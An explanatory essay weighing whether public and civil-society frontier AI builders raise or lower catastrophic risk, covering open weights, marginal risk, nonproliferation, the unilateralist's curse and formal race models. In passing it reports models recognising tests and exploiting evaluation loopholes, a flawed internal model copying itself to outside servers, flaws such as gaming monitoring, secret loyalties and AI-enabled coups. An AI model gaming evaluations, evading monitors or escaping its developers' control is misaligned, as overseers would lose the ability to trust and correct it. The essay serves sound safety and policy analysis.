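# Does spreading frontier AI development to public and civil society builders raise or lower catastrophic risk?

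## What spreading frontier AI development means and which catastrophes are at issue

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest general capability at a given time. A few private companies build nearly all of them. Some researchers, officials and campaigners want governments, universities and nonprofits to build them too, so that control of the technology does not rest with a few firms racing one another. Others want fewer builders under tighter control, because they think each additional builder is one more place from which a dangerous model can leak. Both sides think their approach makes a catastrophe less likely. A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control or self-government.

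No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can settle the dispute by counting cases. The two sides also often argue about different things. "Spreading" can mean anything from granting a university computing time to releasing a finished model to anyone with an internet connection, and people have different catastrophes in mind.

As of December 2026, the strongest models the public can use come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. Chinese companies publish the strongest models that anyone can download. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power (a state such as France or Canada) can match American or Chinese capabilities alone. This helps explain why such states now pool their efforts.

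### Weights, compute, safeguards and evaluations

Frontier AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, explains how these models are trained (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The developer runs vast amounts of text and other data through the network, and when the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it. The result is a file containing the final weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model and can also fine-tune it, which means training it further for their own purposes.

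Training a model from scratch takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which means specialised chips and the infrastructure to run them. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, estimates in *Frontier AI initiative* that the cost of developing a frontier model rises 3.5-fold every year. It also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train one. Cost is therefore a large part of why so few organisations develop frontier models, and public funding could increase their number.

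Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers build some into the weights, by training the model to refuse certain requests or by removing hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Others operate outside the model, such as filters that screen questions and answers, and monitoring that catches suspicious accounts. These external safeguards work only while the developer controls the machines on which the model runs. Once somebody else has the weights, only the built-in safeguards remain, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. They write for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that has a stake in the matter because it publishes weights itself.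 Fine-tuning the largest models still takes substantial compute and skill, but one well-equipped group can remove a model's safeguards and repost it for everyone else.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with mass harm or act beyond its developers' control. Testers might ask it to correct a faulty laboratory procedure, or see how far it can break into a practice network. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a reassuring result could miss a dangerous ability. An ordinary test also shows only the minimum that a malicious user could do with the model's weights. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers who plan to publish weights to first fine-tune their own model for harm and judge it by the most dangerous version that results.

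### Four things called spreading

The mildest form of spreading development is giving outsiders computing power. EUbusiness reports, for instance, that the EU's AI Factories will open a network of supercomputers to European startups, industry and researchers. A share of such a machine helps a university study existing models and build small ones, but a frontier training run costs too much for the share to make it a frontier developer.

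Public bodies can also train complete models that are less capable than frontier models, as Swiss public universities did with the language model Apertus. Such models do not extend what AI can do, and they affect catastrophic risk mostly indirectly. Building them lets public bodies try out methods and gives governments access to people who know how to train models.

Publishing weights is a decision about a finished model, and a company can make it as readily as a university. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, wider access over the internet followed, and the company published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Bengio and colleagues describe access as a scale that runs from a model no outsider can use, through an app or a programming interface, to weights that anyone may download (an open-weight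 model), and finally to weights together with training data and code (a fully open model). A developer can reverse any step before downloadable weights, for example by shutting down an app, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

One or more states can also set up a project to work at the frontier. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced one on 2 December 2026, the European Future AI Initiative. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission to pool public computing capacity and private investment in a research laboratory. The laboratory will be a nonprofit with €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier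 research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the start of work in the second quarter of 2027. The private money averages €160 million a year, which is small compared with the billion-dollar budgets in Epoch AI's estimate. Unless the public computing time is very large, the laboratory may not reach the frontier.

One organisation can do several of these at once, for example by training on a public supercomputer and then publishing the weights, but the arguments about each should be kept separate. Irreversibility is a serious objection to publishing a dangerous model, but it doesn't apply to lending a university chips. Concern about a race applies to a new laboratory at the frontier and barely applies to a model far behind it.

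### Three routes to catastrophe

The most familiar route to catastrophe is misuse, where people deliberately use a model to cause harm, such as by making a biological weapon or attacking the computers that run a power grid. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

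Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it, which can happen without anyone acting maliciously. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. AI has progressed quickly in the year since that judgement. Much of the worry concerns models used inside the companies that make them. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes how these models help build their successors and have access to company code and training infrastructure, so a flawed one could copy itself to outside servers or pass its flaws on to the next generation.

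The third danger is a seizure of power, in which a small group uses its control of advanced AI to escape ordinary political checks. Until now, anyone who wanted to rule without consent has needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, and those people could refuse. A group with sole control of AI that could do this work would need far fewer people.

A measure such as publishing a model's weights can lower some of these risks while raising others. Tse and colleagues count "diffusion of power" among the benefits of publication, since it lets people outside a few rich firms and countries develop, evaluate and govern AI. It also gives safety researchers the direct access to a model's internals that some of their work requires. But it makes the model available to people who will remove its safeguards. Someone who mainly fears a takeover by one company or government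 may be more willing to accept that risk than someone who mainly fears an engineered pandemic.

Delaying public release can also reduce one risk while increasing another. AI Frontiers proposes using the months between a capability's first appearance inside a company and its public release as an "adaptation buffer", in which, for instance, security firms find and repair software flaws before attackers have the same tools. But during those months only the company and its chosen partners have the capability, so someone worried about concentrated power would want to shorten the delay.

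Wider access does not always protect against a seizure of power. *mythos and ai enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Anthropic's Mythos model as its case and argues that as similar hacking ability reaches competitors and eventually open models, fewer people will be needed to cause targeted political disruption. The disagreement is about who is likely to try to seize power. Wider access weakens a usurper who already holds the strongest model, but it strengthens a small faction that currently has none.

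The effect of open weights on loss of control is harder to determine. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse. But the field has little evidence of any kind, and their own list of accident risks includes flaws, such as an ability to game monitoring, that spread from one base model into many products. Bengio and colleagues add that the developer of a downloadable model cannot make its users install a repair, whereas a closed model with such a flaw is at least held in one place.

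### Marginal risk

It is more useful to ask how much danger a model adds than whether it is dangerous. This added danger is called marginal risk, and it is the chance of harm if a model is released minus the chance if it is not. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed a method for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out the steps. The assessor first specifies the threat, then works out how large it is without open models and what defences already exist. After that, the assessor looks for evidence of what the release would add, considers how hard that addition would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

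A model's risk has to be judged against what already exists, because otherwise almost any source of knowledge would count as dangerous. A model that explains how a known disease spreads adds almost no risk if a textbook does the same. The added risk may be large if the model can work out why an experiment failed, unless an equally able model is already free to download. A closed model is less useful to an attacker if it refuses harmful requests and its owner monitors for abuse, so a weaker model without safeguards can still add risk even when a stronger closed one exists. For that reason, Tse and colleagues set the danger threshold at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for closed ones. They also advise that releases well below the frontier need only light measures, but this is safe only while those releases also fall below the lower threshold.

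Kapoor and colleagues found the research of the time insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much risk such models add compared with closed ones. Bengio and colleagues also point out a problem with judging releases by marginal risk, which is that small increases can compound. Suppose each of ten successive releases raises the chance of some harm by 5 per cent of its previous level. Each release looks tolerable on its own and then becomes part of the baseline for reviewing the next, but after the tenth the chance of harm is about 63 per cent higher than at the start.

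Kapoor and colleagues devised the method to assess misuse of models with published weights, but the same comparison works for any form of spreading AI development. A world with a new European laboratory should be compared with one in which American and Chinese companies continue without it, not with a world without AI. The comparison also has to include how those companies respond to the new laboratory, which makes the effect on risk harder to calculate.

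### Five questions to ask of any new builder

1. How does it change the number of developers at the frontier? A computing grant or a trailing model leaves the number as it was, while a new frontier laboratory adds one. A joint project could also lower the count, if its members would otherwise each have built their own.

2. How cautious is it? CFG, writing about an earlier plan by France, Germany and the Commission, expects a public-private nonprofit to escape the commercial and geopolitical pressure to "release or perish". This is a forecast about an organisation that did not yet exist, and the same text urges Europe to act at once so as "to not miss the boat".

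3. Who obtains copies of its models? Some receive them by the builder's choice and others may steal them. CFG warns that valuable research would make the European project a target for espionage. Stolen weights could carry the dangers of published ones without any of the preparation that a responsible release involves.

4. How fast do its rivals go? A newcomer that threatens to catch up may lead others to cut short their testing, and one that shares safety methods may make caution cheaper for everyone. A builder far behind may change nobody's pace.

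5. How well can outsiders check it? The companies' strongest models spend months out of sight of the public, policymakers and independent auditors, as AI Frontiers describes. Public ownership does not cure this by itself, since a state project that handles security-sensitive work has its own reasons for secrecy. Outside checks also do not depend on public building. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported, and governments could require such tests of private companies without training a single model themselves.

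## The policy arguments for public builders and for nonproliferation

### The case for public AI

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, published in September 2024 by Vanderbilt law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and former White House official Alex Pascal, proposes that the US government build AI itself. It rejects an argument often made by American technology executives, that the United States can stay ahead of China only by relying on its leading AI companies and leaving them unrestrained. Under "public AI", the government would own and run parts of the supply chain, including data centres, datasets and models, with its own staff. It would also regulate private AI companies much as it has regulated railways and telephone networks. A firm that controls one part of the chain could not use it to dominate the next, and it would have to serve all customers on equal terms. The proposal concerns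 who builds models and leaves aside the dispute over open and closed models, which is about who receives copies.

Sitaraman and Pascal expect public AI to make the state more resilient. A government that buys all its AI from a few firms depends on their competence and goodwill. They cite Elon Musk, who withheld his company's Starlink satellite service to stop a Ukrainian attack, and the outage that the security firm CrowdStrike caused in 2024. With its own models and data centres, the government would have a fallback when a supplier failed or refused. It would also have staff who could judge what suppliers were selling.

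They also expect more accountability, because Congress, the courts and the press can question public employees more easily than private ones. They think companies invest too little in safety research, and that the government needs its own frontier models to do that research well. If an AI system turned out to have catastrophic abilities, they would want public employees to encounter it first, because those employees would work in a closed, classified facility and have no commercial reason to release the system early. The government also has decades of experience guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples.

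These arguments require builders of very different sizes. Public employees can learn to judge a contractor's product by working on modest models, but they can be the first to encounter a dangerous capability only if their laboratory is ahead of the companies, and no public laboratory is. A classified facility would also weaken the accountability that public builders are meant to provide, since journalists could not inspect it. Sitaraman and Pascal admit that the government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected citizens' data in bulk, and they ask for strict privacy rules and independent oversight.

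In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood, who has worked on government supercomputers and in the AI infrastructure business, objects mainly that the government would struggle to hire and keep skilled staff. Lockwood thinks the Vanderbilt proposal treats hiring as just a matter of spending more money. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff", but Lockwood says that no such people exist in AI, and that experts trained by the government will leave unless it offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that suits its best performers. Lockwood also expects most of the money to go on duplicating infrastructure that companies have already built, and only a little on the public applications that make the idea attractive. Another objection is that government moves too slowly, because it still regards six-month-old ideas as recent when the AI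 industry considers them long out of date.

Sitaraman and Pascal had anticipated the points about cost and speed. They answered that public AI would complement private AI, and that the American government had delivered the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and Operation Warp Speed, its effort to speed up Covid vaccines. But the Manhattan Project did not have to compete for staff with private firms that were already ahead, and Warp Speed worked largely by paying private companies. Warp Speed is closer to Lockwood's alternative, a partnership like those American national laboratories have long had with computer makers. Partnership is cheaper and faster, but it leaves the government dependent on suppliers, which is the problem Sitaraman and Pascal set out to solve.

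Lockwood's objections are much stronger against a public laboratory that tries to match the leading companies than against one that trains smaller models to build expertise. European proponents want the first kind. CFG's case for a nonprofit laboratory rests on the same distrust of commercial motives as the Vanderbilt paper's, and such a laboratory would also face the hiring problem.

### Concentrated power and the single project

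A different argument for having several builders is that a single builder could become too powerful. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, examines proposals to merge Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Forethought calls the piece a rough note and updated it in March 2025.

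Forethought gives several reasons why a single project would make a coup easier. A sole developer could keep its best system for itself because it would have no competitors to keep up with by selling it. Without rivals of similar skill, few outsiders could detect a secret loyalty, which is hidden training that makes a system serve one person or faction. The project would also work closely with the government, so those who controlled the AI and those who controlled the state would be less able to check each other. A company that pulled far ahead of its competitors would pose the same danger. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes the possibility that AI improves so quickly that whoever first builds AGI becomes in effect a world government.

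Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion about a state project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Advocates of such a project say it would give the United States a decisive advantage over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman reply that a system that powerful would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home. They add that racing would force the project to proceed quickly and in secret, without public debate.

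There are also good arguments for a single project. Western companies would no longer race one another, and thieves would have fewer security systems to break into. Pooled computing power might lengthen the American lead over China, and a country with a long lead can pause when its systems become dangerous without falling behind. Forethought doubts that these benefits would be large. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the weights. Governments could also use regulation to restrain a race among Western companies, which sometimes compete to look safer than one another. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would "probably" do net harm because it would concentrate power, but its firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident either way.

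A single project could have built-in checks, such as letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, or legally barring the project from lobbying or buying media companies. Forethought considers such checks weaker than competition, because a government can later drop them, while a company that stops selling its best product loses customers.

A public builder therefore protects against a coup only if it is independent of whoever might attempt one. A federal laboratory that answers to the president adds little protection against a president who wants to stay in power. A university with legal autonomy or a laboratory in an allied country would add more, if its staff knew enough to spot a hidden loyalty. A project shared among governments might also help, since no single government would control it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this option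 but presents the work as unfinished.

### Keeping dangerous capabilities from rogue actors

Nonproliferation means limiting how many actors can obtain a dangerous capability. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out a detailed version of it in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They worry most about expert-level virology and hacking capabilities, which they want to keep from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They do not expect to keep these capabilities from China or other great powers.

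Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence for the great powers. If one state seemed about to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals could sabotage the project, first with spies and hackers and, as a last resort, with missiles. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that an American Manhattan Project for AI would be dangerous because satellites could see it and China would have strong reason to disable it.

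Deterrence does not work on terrorists, so the strategy limits what they can obtain, and it does so by three means:

- *Compute security* means knowing where the advanced chips are. Sellers would need licences that name each buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where the buyer had declared them. Changes to the chips' built-in software could let them report their location and shut down if someone moved them across a forbidden border.
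- *Information security* means protecting model weights and research ideas. The aim is to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who might leak weights on principle. Stopping a superpower's spies as well could take years of extreme effort. It would also drive away foreign researchers, since Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies.
- *AI security* means making models hard to misuse. Besides the usual safeguards, developers would check the identity of customers who need sensitive help, such as virologists. Governments would test these safeguards, and the law would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm.

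Hendrycks and colleagues also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist. They think open publication may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because it is irreversible and because terrorists are much more likely than states to use a biological weapon.

This nonproliferation strategy conflicts less with public building than the slogans on each side suggest. The paper describes it as "multipolar" and rejects a monopoly on advanced AI. A national laboratory could follow the strategy's rules by guarding its weights and screening its users, but a private company would break the central rule if it released the weights of a model with expert-level virology skills. The strategy does conflict with builders that aim to publish everything and with those that cannot afford to secure their models.

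### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several well-meaning builders each have a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each decides alone whether to publish it. A single misjudgement is enough to put the weights on the internet. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem and gave it a simple mathematical form in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of n builders has a probability p of wrongly judging the release safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

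If each builder has an independent 5 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 23 per cent for five builders and 64 per cent for twenty. The 5 per cent is only illustrative, and at 1 per cent the figures fall to 5 and 18 per cent. Under this formula, the risk depends on the number of decisions rather than organisations, so five builders who each judge four dangerous models run the same 64 per cent risk as twenty builders who each judge one.

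The unilateralist's curse can arise even when no one is reckless. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too low as too high. The average estimate may be accurate, but the most optimistic person is the one who acts. Their examples include the hydrogen bomb. Only four governments are thought to have known how it worked until the late 1970s, and each kept the secret. Then staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy did more harm than good.

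Sharing information is one way to weaken the curse. Builders who exchange test results can correct one another's mistakes. If they all rely on the same tests, their errors also become correlated, and if they always err together, twenty builders are no more likely to release the model than one. But a flaw in the shared tests would mislead all of them at once.

Builders can also allow for the curse by demanding stronger evidence before they act. Suppose four people are judging an action whose true value is −1, and their typical error is 1. If each acts whenever their own estimate is above zero, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, where good and bad actions are equally common, four people do best to act only on estimates above 1. That threshold lowers the chance in this example to about 9 per cent.

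A common rule can do better still. A LessWrong post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, analyses a group in which each member has a 75 per cent chance of judging a risky publication correctly. If 15 such people all follow their own judgement, somebody will almost certainly publish a harmful paper. Suppose instead that each one reasons, "if my decision matters, everyone else must have decided against this". In the equilibrium that the post derives, a member who favours publication then goes ahead only about 15 per cent of the time. By the post's formulas, the group would still publish a harmful paper about 43 per cent of the time and fail to publish a beneficial one about 18 per cent of the time. With a majority vote, the chance of publishing a harmful paper is below 2 per cent. A vote works only if the losers obey it, so a release rule for AI would need enforcement. Voting also works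 badly if everyone shares the same mistaken belief.

n should count only the builders that have a dangerous model. If two of twenty public laboratories can reach the dangerous level, and each has a 5 per cent chance of releasing its model by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken release is about 10 per cent. Counting all twenty would put it at 64 per cent. But as training gets cheaper, laboratories that are harmless today may later reach today's dangerous level.

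Bostrom and colleagues recognise that requiring everyone's consent would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic member could then block something good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* also cites their concession that the historical record does not clearly support holding back from acting alone. Societies have often benefited from people who acted without permission. That is a good reason not to require holding back in every case, but it is a weaker reason for releasing a file that nobody can recall and that might help someone start a pandemic.

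### Adaptation and its limits

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner accepts that terrorists might use advanced AI to kill thousands or millions of people. She disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about how long anyone can keep terrorists from getting that capability. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly once someone has reached it. A policy that targets the frontier can concentrate on a few giant computing clusters, while one that targets a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, has to watch more people every year, so it would become steadily more intrusive and still fail.

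*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives figures showing how quickly other developers can catch up with a leading model. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, another company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 an estimated 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3.

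Toner would use the delay as an adaptation buffer that lasts until the ability is widely available, not just until a company releases its model. During that time governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, invest in vaccines that work against many pathogens, and help power companies and hospitals repair their computer systems. Toner also supports modest efforts to lengthen the buffer, such as holding back open releases of frontier models, but objects to a regime that tries to keep an ability out of circulation indefinitely.

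Bernardi and colleagues sort such defences by when they intervene. For a cyberattack on a power grid, international agreements to prosecute hackers may discourage the attempt, and better defensive software may make it fail. If the attack succeeds, spare equipment and a repair plan limit the damage. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI itself, and add that a society that adapts well can allow more open development at the same level of risk.

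Advocates of nonproliferation can accept the argument for adaptation and still object that adaptation takes too long. Stockpiling vaccines or rebuilding a hospital network takes years, while the ability to attack may spread in months. Hendrycks and colleagues also stress that an engineered pathogen can copy itself, so a single failure of defence could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Toner concedes part of this and is pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. The argument for adaptation also does not cover loss of control, because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. Progress during 2026 has been fast enough to make both problems important.

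The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan add an argument about liberty in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, restricts people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses the normal democratic process. Strictly enforcing nonproliferation would mean licensing models, restricting open weights, and perhaps limiting researchers' travel. The American government once treated encryption software as a weapon and investigated a programmer for releasing it. Courts and later administrations undid those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer paying experts to find flaws in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids. They admit that this requires many agencies to cooperate, which the American government does badly, and they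 think this difficulty explains why giving orders to a few companies is appealing.

Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. They argue against licensing AI developers because good practice changes too fast for regulators, and they would rely on testing and legal liability instead. They would ban the publication of models that have the skill of an expert virologist, and this stated limit meets the demand in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that advocates say where they would stop. But the limit doesn't settle the problem Toner raises, because the ban might have to bind five organisations at first and hundreds a few years later, some of them in countries that never agreed to it. Liability might also fall hardest on nonprofits, since a small institute that publishes weights can neither monitor how people use them nor pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

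Kapoor and Narayanan say that open models trail closed ones by a few months at most, and they conclude that nonproliferation achieves little. But a few months is also too short to put in place most of the defences that they and Toner recommend. A short delay is therefore a reason to start on those defences before a dangerous ability appears, and it makes each extra month that controls add more valuable.

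### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Much of the case for nonproliferation draws on the treaties and inspections that have limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons why the comparison fails.

1. AI has far more uses. Weapons are the most important application of nuclear technology in world politics, whereas most uses of AI are civilian. Restrictions on AI therefore cost much more in lost benefits.

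2. AI has no ingredient that a few countries can withhold from everyone else. Advanced chips come closest, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them with machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have moved large numbers of chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. A finished model is also a file that anyone can copy at no cost.

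3. A country's position in the world changes when it acquires even one crude nuclear weapon. The strategic value of AI rises gradually with its quality, so it has no single threshold for a treaty to guard.

Hendrycks and colleagues would dispute the second point most. Inspectors can count chips because they are physical objects, and the amount of compute behind a model predicts its benchmark scores with a correlation above 95 per cent. They concede that some chips would evade controls, and claim only that fewer working chips would reach smugglers. Their comparison also covers chemical and biological weapons, which governments have controlled with some success even though the ingredients have many civilian uses.

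Toner's distinction between the frontier and a fixed level of ability shows where each side is right. A frontier training run may need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide, so chip controls can limit how many organisations build frontier models, but they cannot stop someone from running a downloaded model on eight chips in a basement. Chip controls are therefore better suited to managing competition among states than to stopping terrorists, although Hendrycks and colleagues propose them mainly for the latter. Keeping the weights of dangerous models unpublished and secure is more likely to stop terrorists.

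The third point is less reassuring than it was in 2025. The AI Frontiers essay says superintelligence might one day give its first owner a lasting advantage, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. Even without superintelligence, AI can gradually improve until it reaches a dangerous threshold, such as enabling a novice to make a pathogen. The essay also says it is uncertain whether AI's help with such weapons is real or hypothetical. Since it was published, developers have added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models provide such help.

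### Whether public builders would be more cautious

Governments are free of commercial pressure but still compete with rival states, which weakens the assumption, common in arguments for public builders, that an organisation without shareholders will take fewer risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how the idea of a race with China has taken hold in Washington. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration has promised to remove regulations that it thinks stand in the way. Rendall and colleagues warn that this pressure could lead states to neglect safety, as competition can lead companies to do. They also warn of dangers that companies do not pose in the same way,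 such as war and the automation of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

Governments also want some of the dangerous abilities that safety testers look for. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary pause on dangerous AI partly because "militaries desire precisely these hazardous capabilities". A military laboratory may want a model that can break into power grids, even though a company would consider that ability a liability. The laboratory might guard the model closely, which would reduce the risk of theft by terrorists, and still build more capable versions as quickly as it could.

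A race among states is not inevitable. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. Katzke and Futerman argue that each side would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to, though their argument depends on the assumptions of formal race models. If they are right, a public project that inspectors could visit might reassure rivals, but a secret one, such as the classified facility that Sitaraman and Pascal favour for containing a dangerous system, would alarm them.

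In the Vanderbilt paper, Sitaraman and Pascal call for public AI both to advance safety research and to help the United States compete with China, and they speak of a "sprint" to build it. A laboratory with both goals would have to choose between them whenever a safety test might delay a model that the armed forces wanted.

Public universities and nonprofits have less reason to take part in a military race and may be in no hurry to train a dangerous model. But if they had one, they would be under more pressure than a military laboratory to release the weights, because academics build careers by publishing and many volunteer projects exist to give their models away.

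## Formal models of adding developers to a race

A new laboratory, even a careful one, can raise the chance of a catastrophe by making existing laboratories hurry, or lower it by giving them a reason to slow down. Economists and political scientists study such reactions with game theory. They give each developer a goal, such as profit or victory, and look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. The conclusions follow from the assumptions, so a model can show which features of a race raise or lower the risk. It cannot show how likely a catastrophe is, because nobody has measured the model's inputs.

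### Why one more team can make the others careless

Several later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016), which models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward rivals. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

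Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each then chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that figure is above 1. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning by an amount that does not depend on the number of rivals. It also makes the team more likely to cause a disaster in cases where it would have won anyway. With n evenly matched teams, those cases occur only one time in n, so this drawback shrinks as teams join. With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five.

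Adding teams to a race can lower the risk of disaster. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', strong teams can be careful and only weak teams cut corners on safety. When μ is large, capability matters much more than corner-cutting, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. By the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. With μ at 1, it rises from 56 to 72 per cent. The danger of adding another builder therefore depends partly on how much a developer can gain by skimping on safety. A poorly funded laboratory probably cannot make up a billion-dollar funding gap that way, but skimping might decide a race between two evenly matched companies.

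The model also implied that teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. When enmity is high, the risk is greater if teams know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. This complicates the case for using public builders to make AI development more open.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. They model a race between two states in which the one with the lower score can win by luck. A parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how reliably the leader wins. In the case they plot, public information is more dangerous than private only when m is above 6. When m is 6, a state with a lead of 0.1, on a scale where complete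 safety lowers its score by 1, wins about 65 per cent of the time. When m is lower, public information makes the race safer overall, because states that discover they are far apart compete less hard, and this outweighs the extra risks taken by states that discover they are level.

Their historical examples show both effects. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of a missile arsenal it did not have. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. Accurate public figures might have prevented much of this buildup. By contrast, Sputnik showed the Americans in 1957 that a close rival had moved ahead, and they rushed their own delayed satellite programme.

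A public institute that measured and published what each company's models can do might therefore reduce risk in a lopsided race but raise it in a close one. The danger would probably grow as the companies neared their goal. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a race becomes more decisive once the remaining steps are clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942, American officials could forecast how long the work would take, and speed began to take priority over caution.

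### Speed and safety from one budget

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of existential catastrophe but delays AGI. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

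They also identify a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In smaller markets, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda's explanation, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, is that a firm that dropped out would still suffer any catastrophe a competitor caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This would explain why company leaders warn of disaster while investing billions, and why they sometimes ask for rules that would bind everyone.

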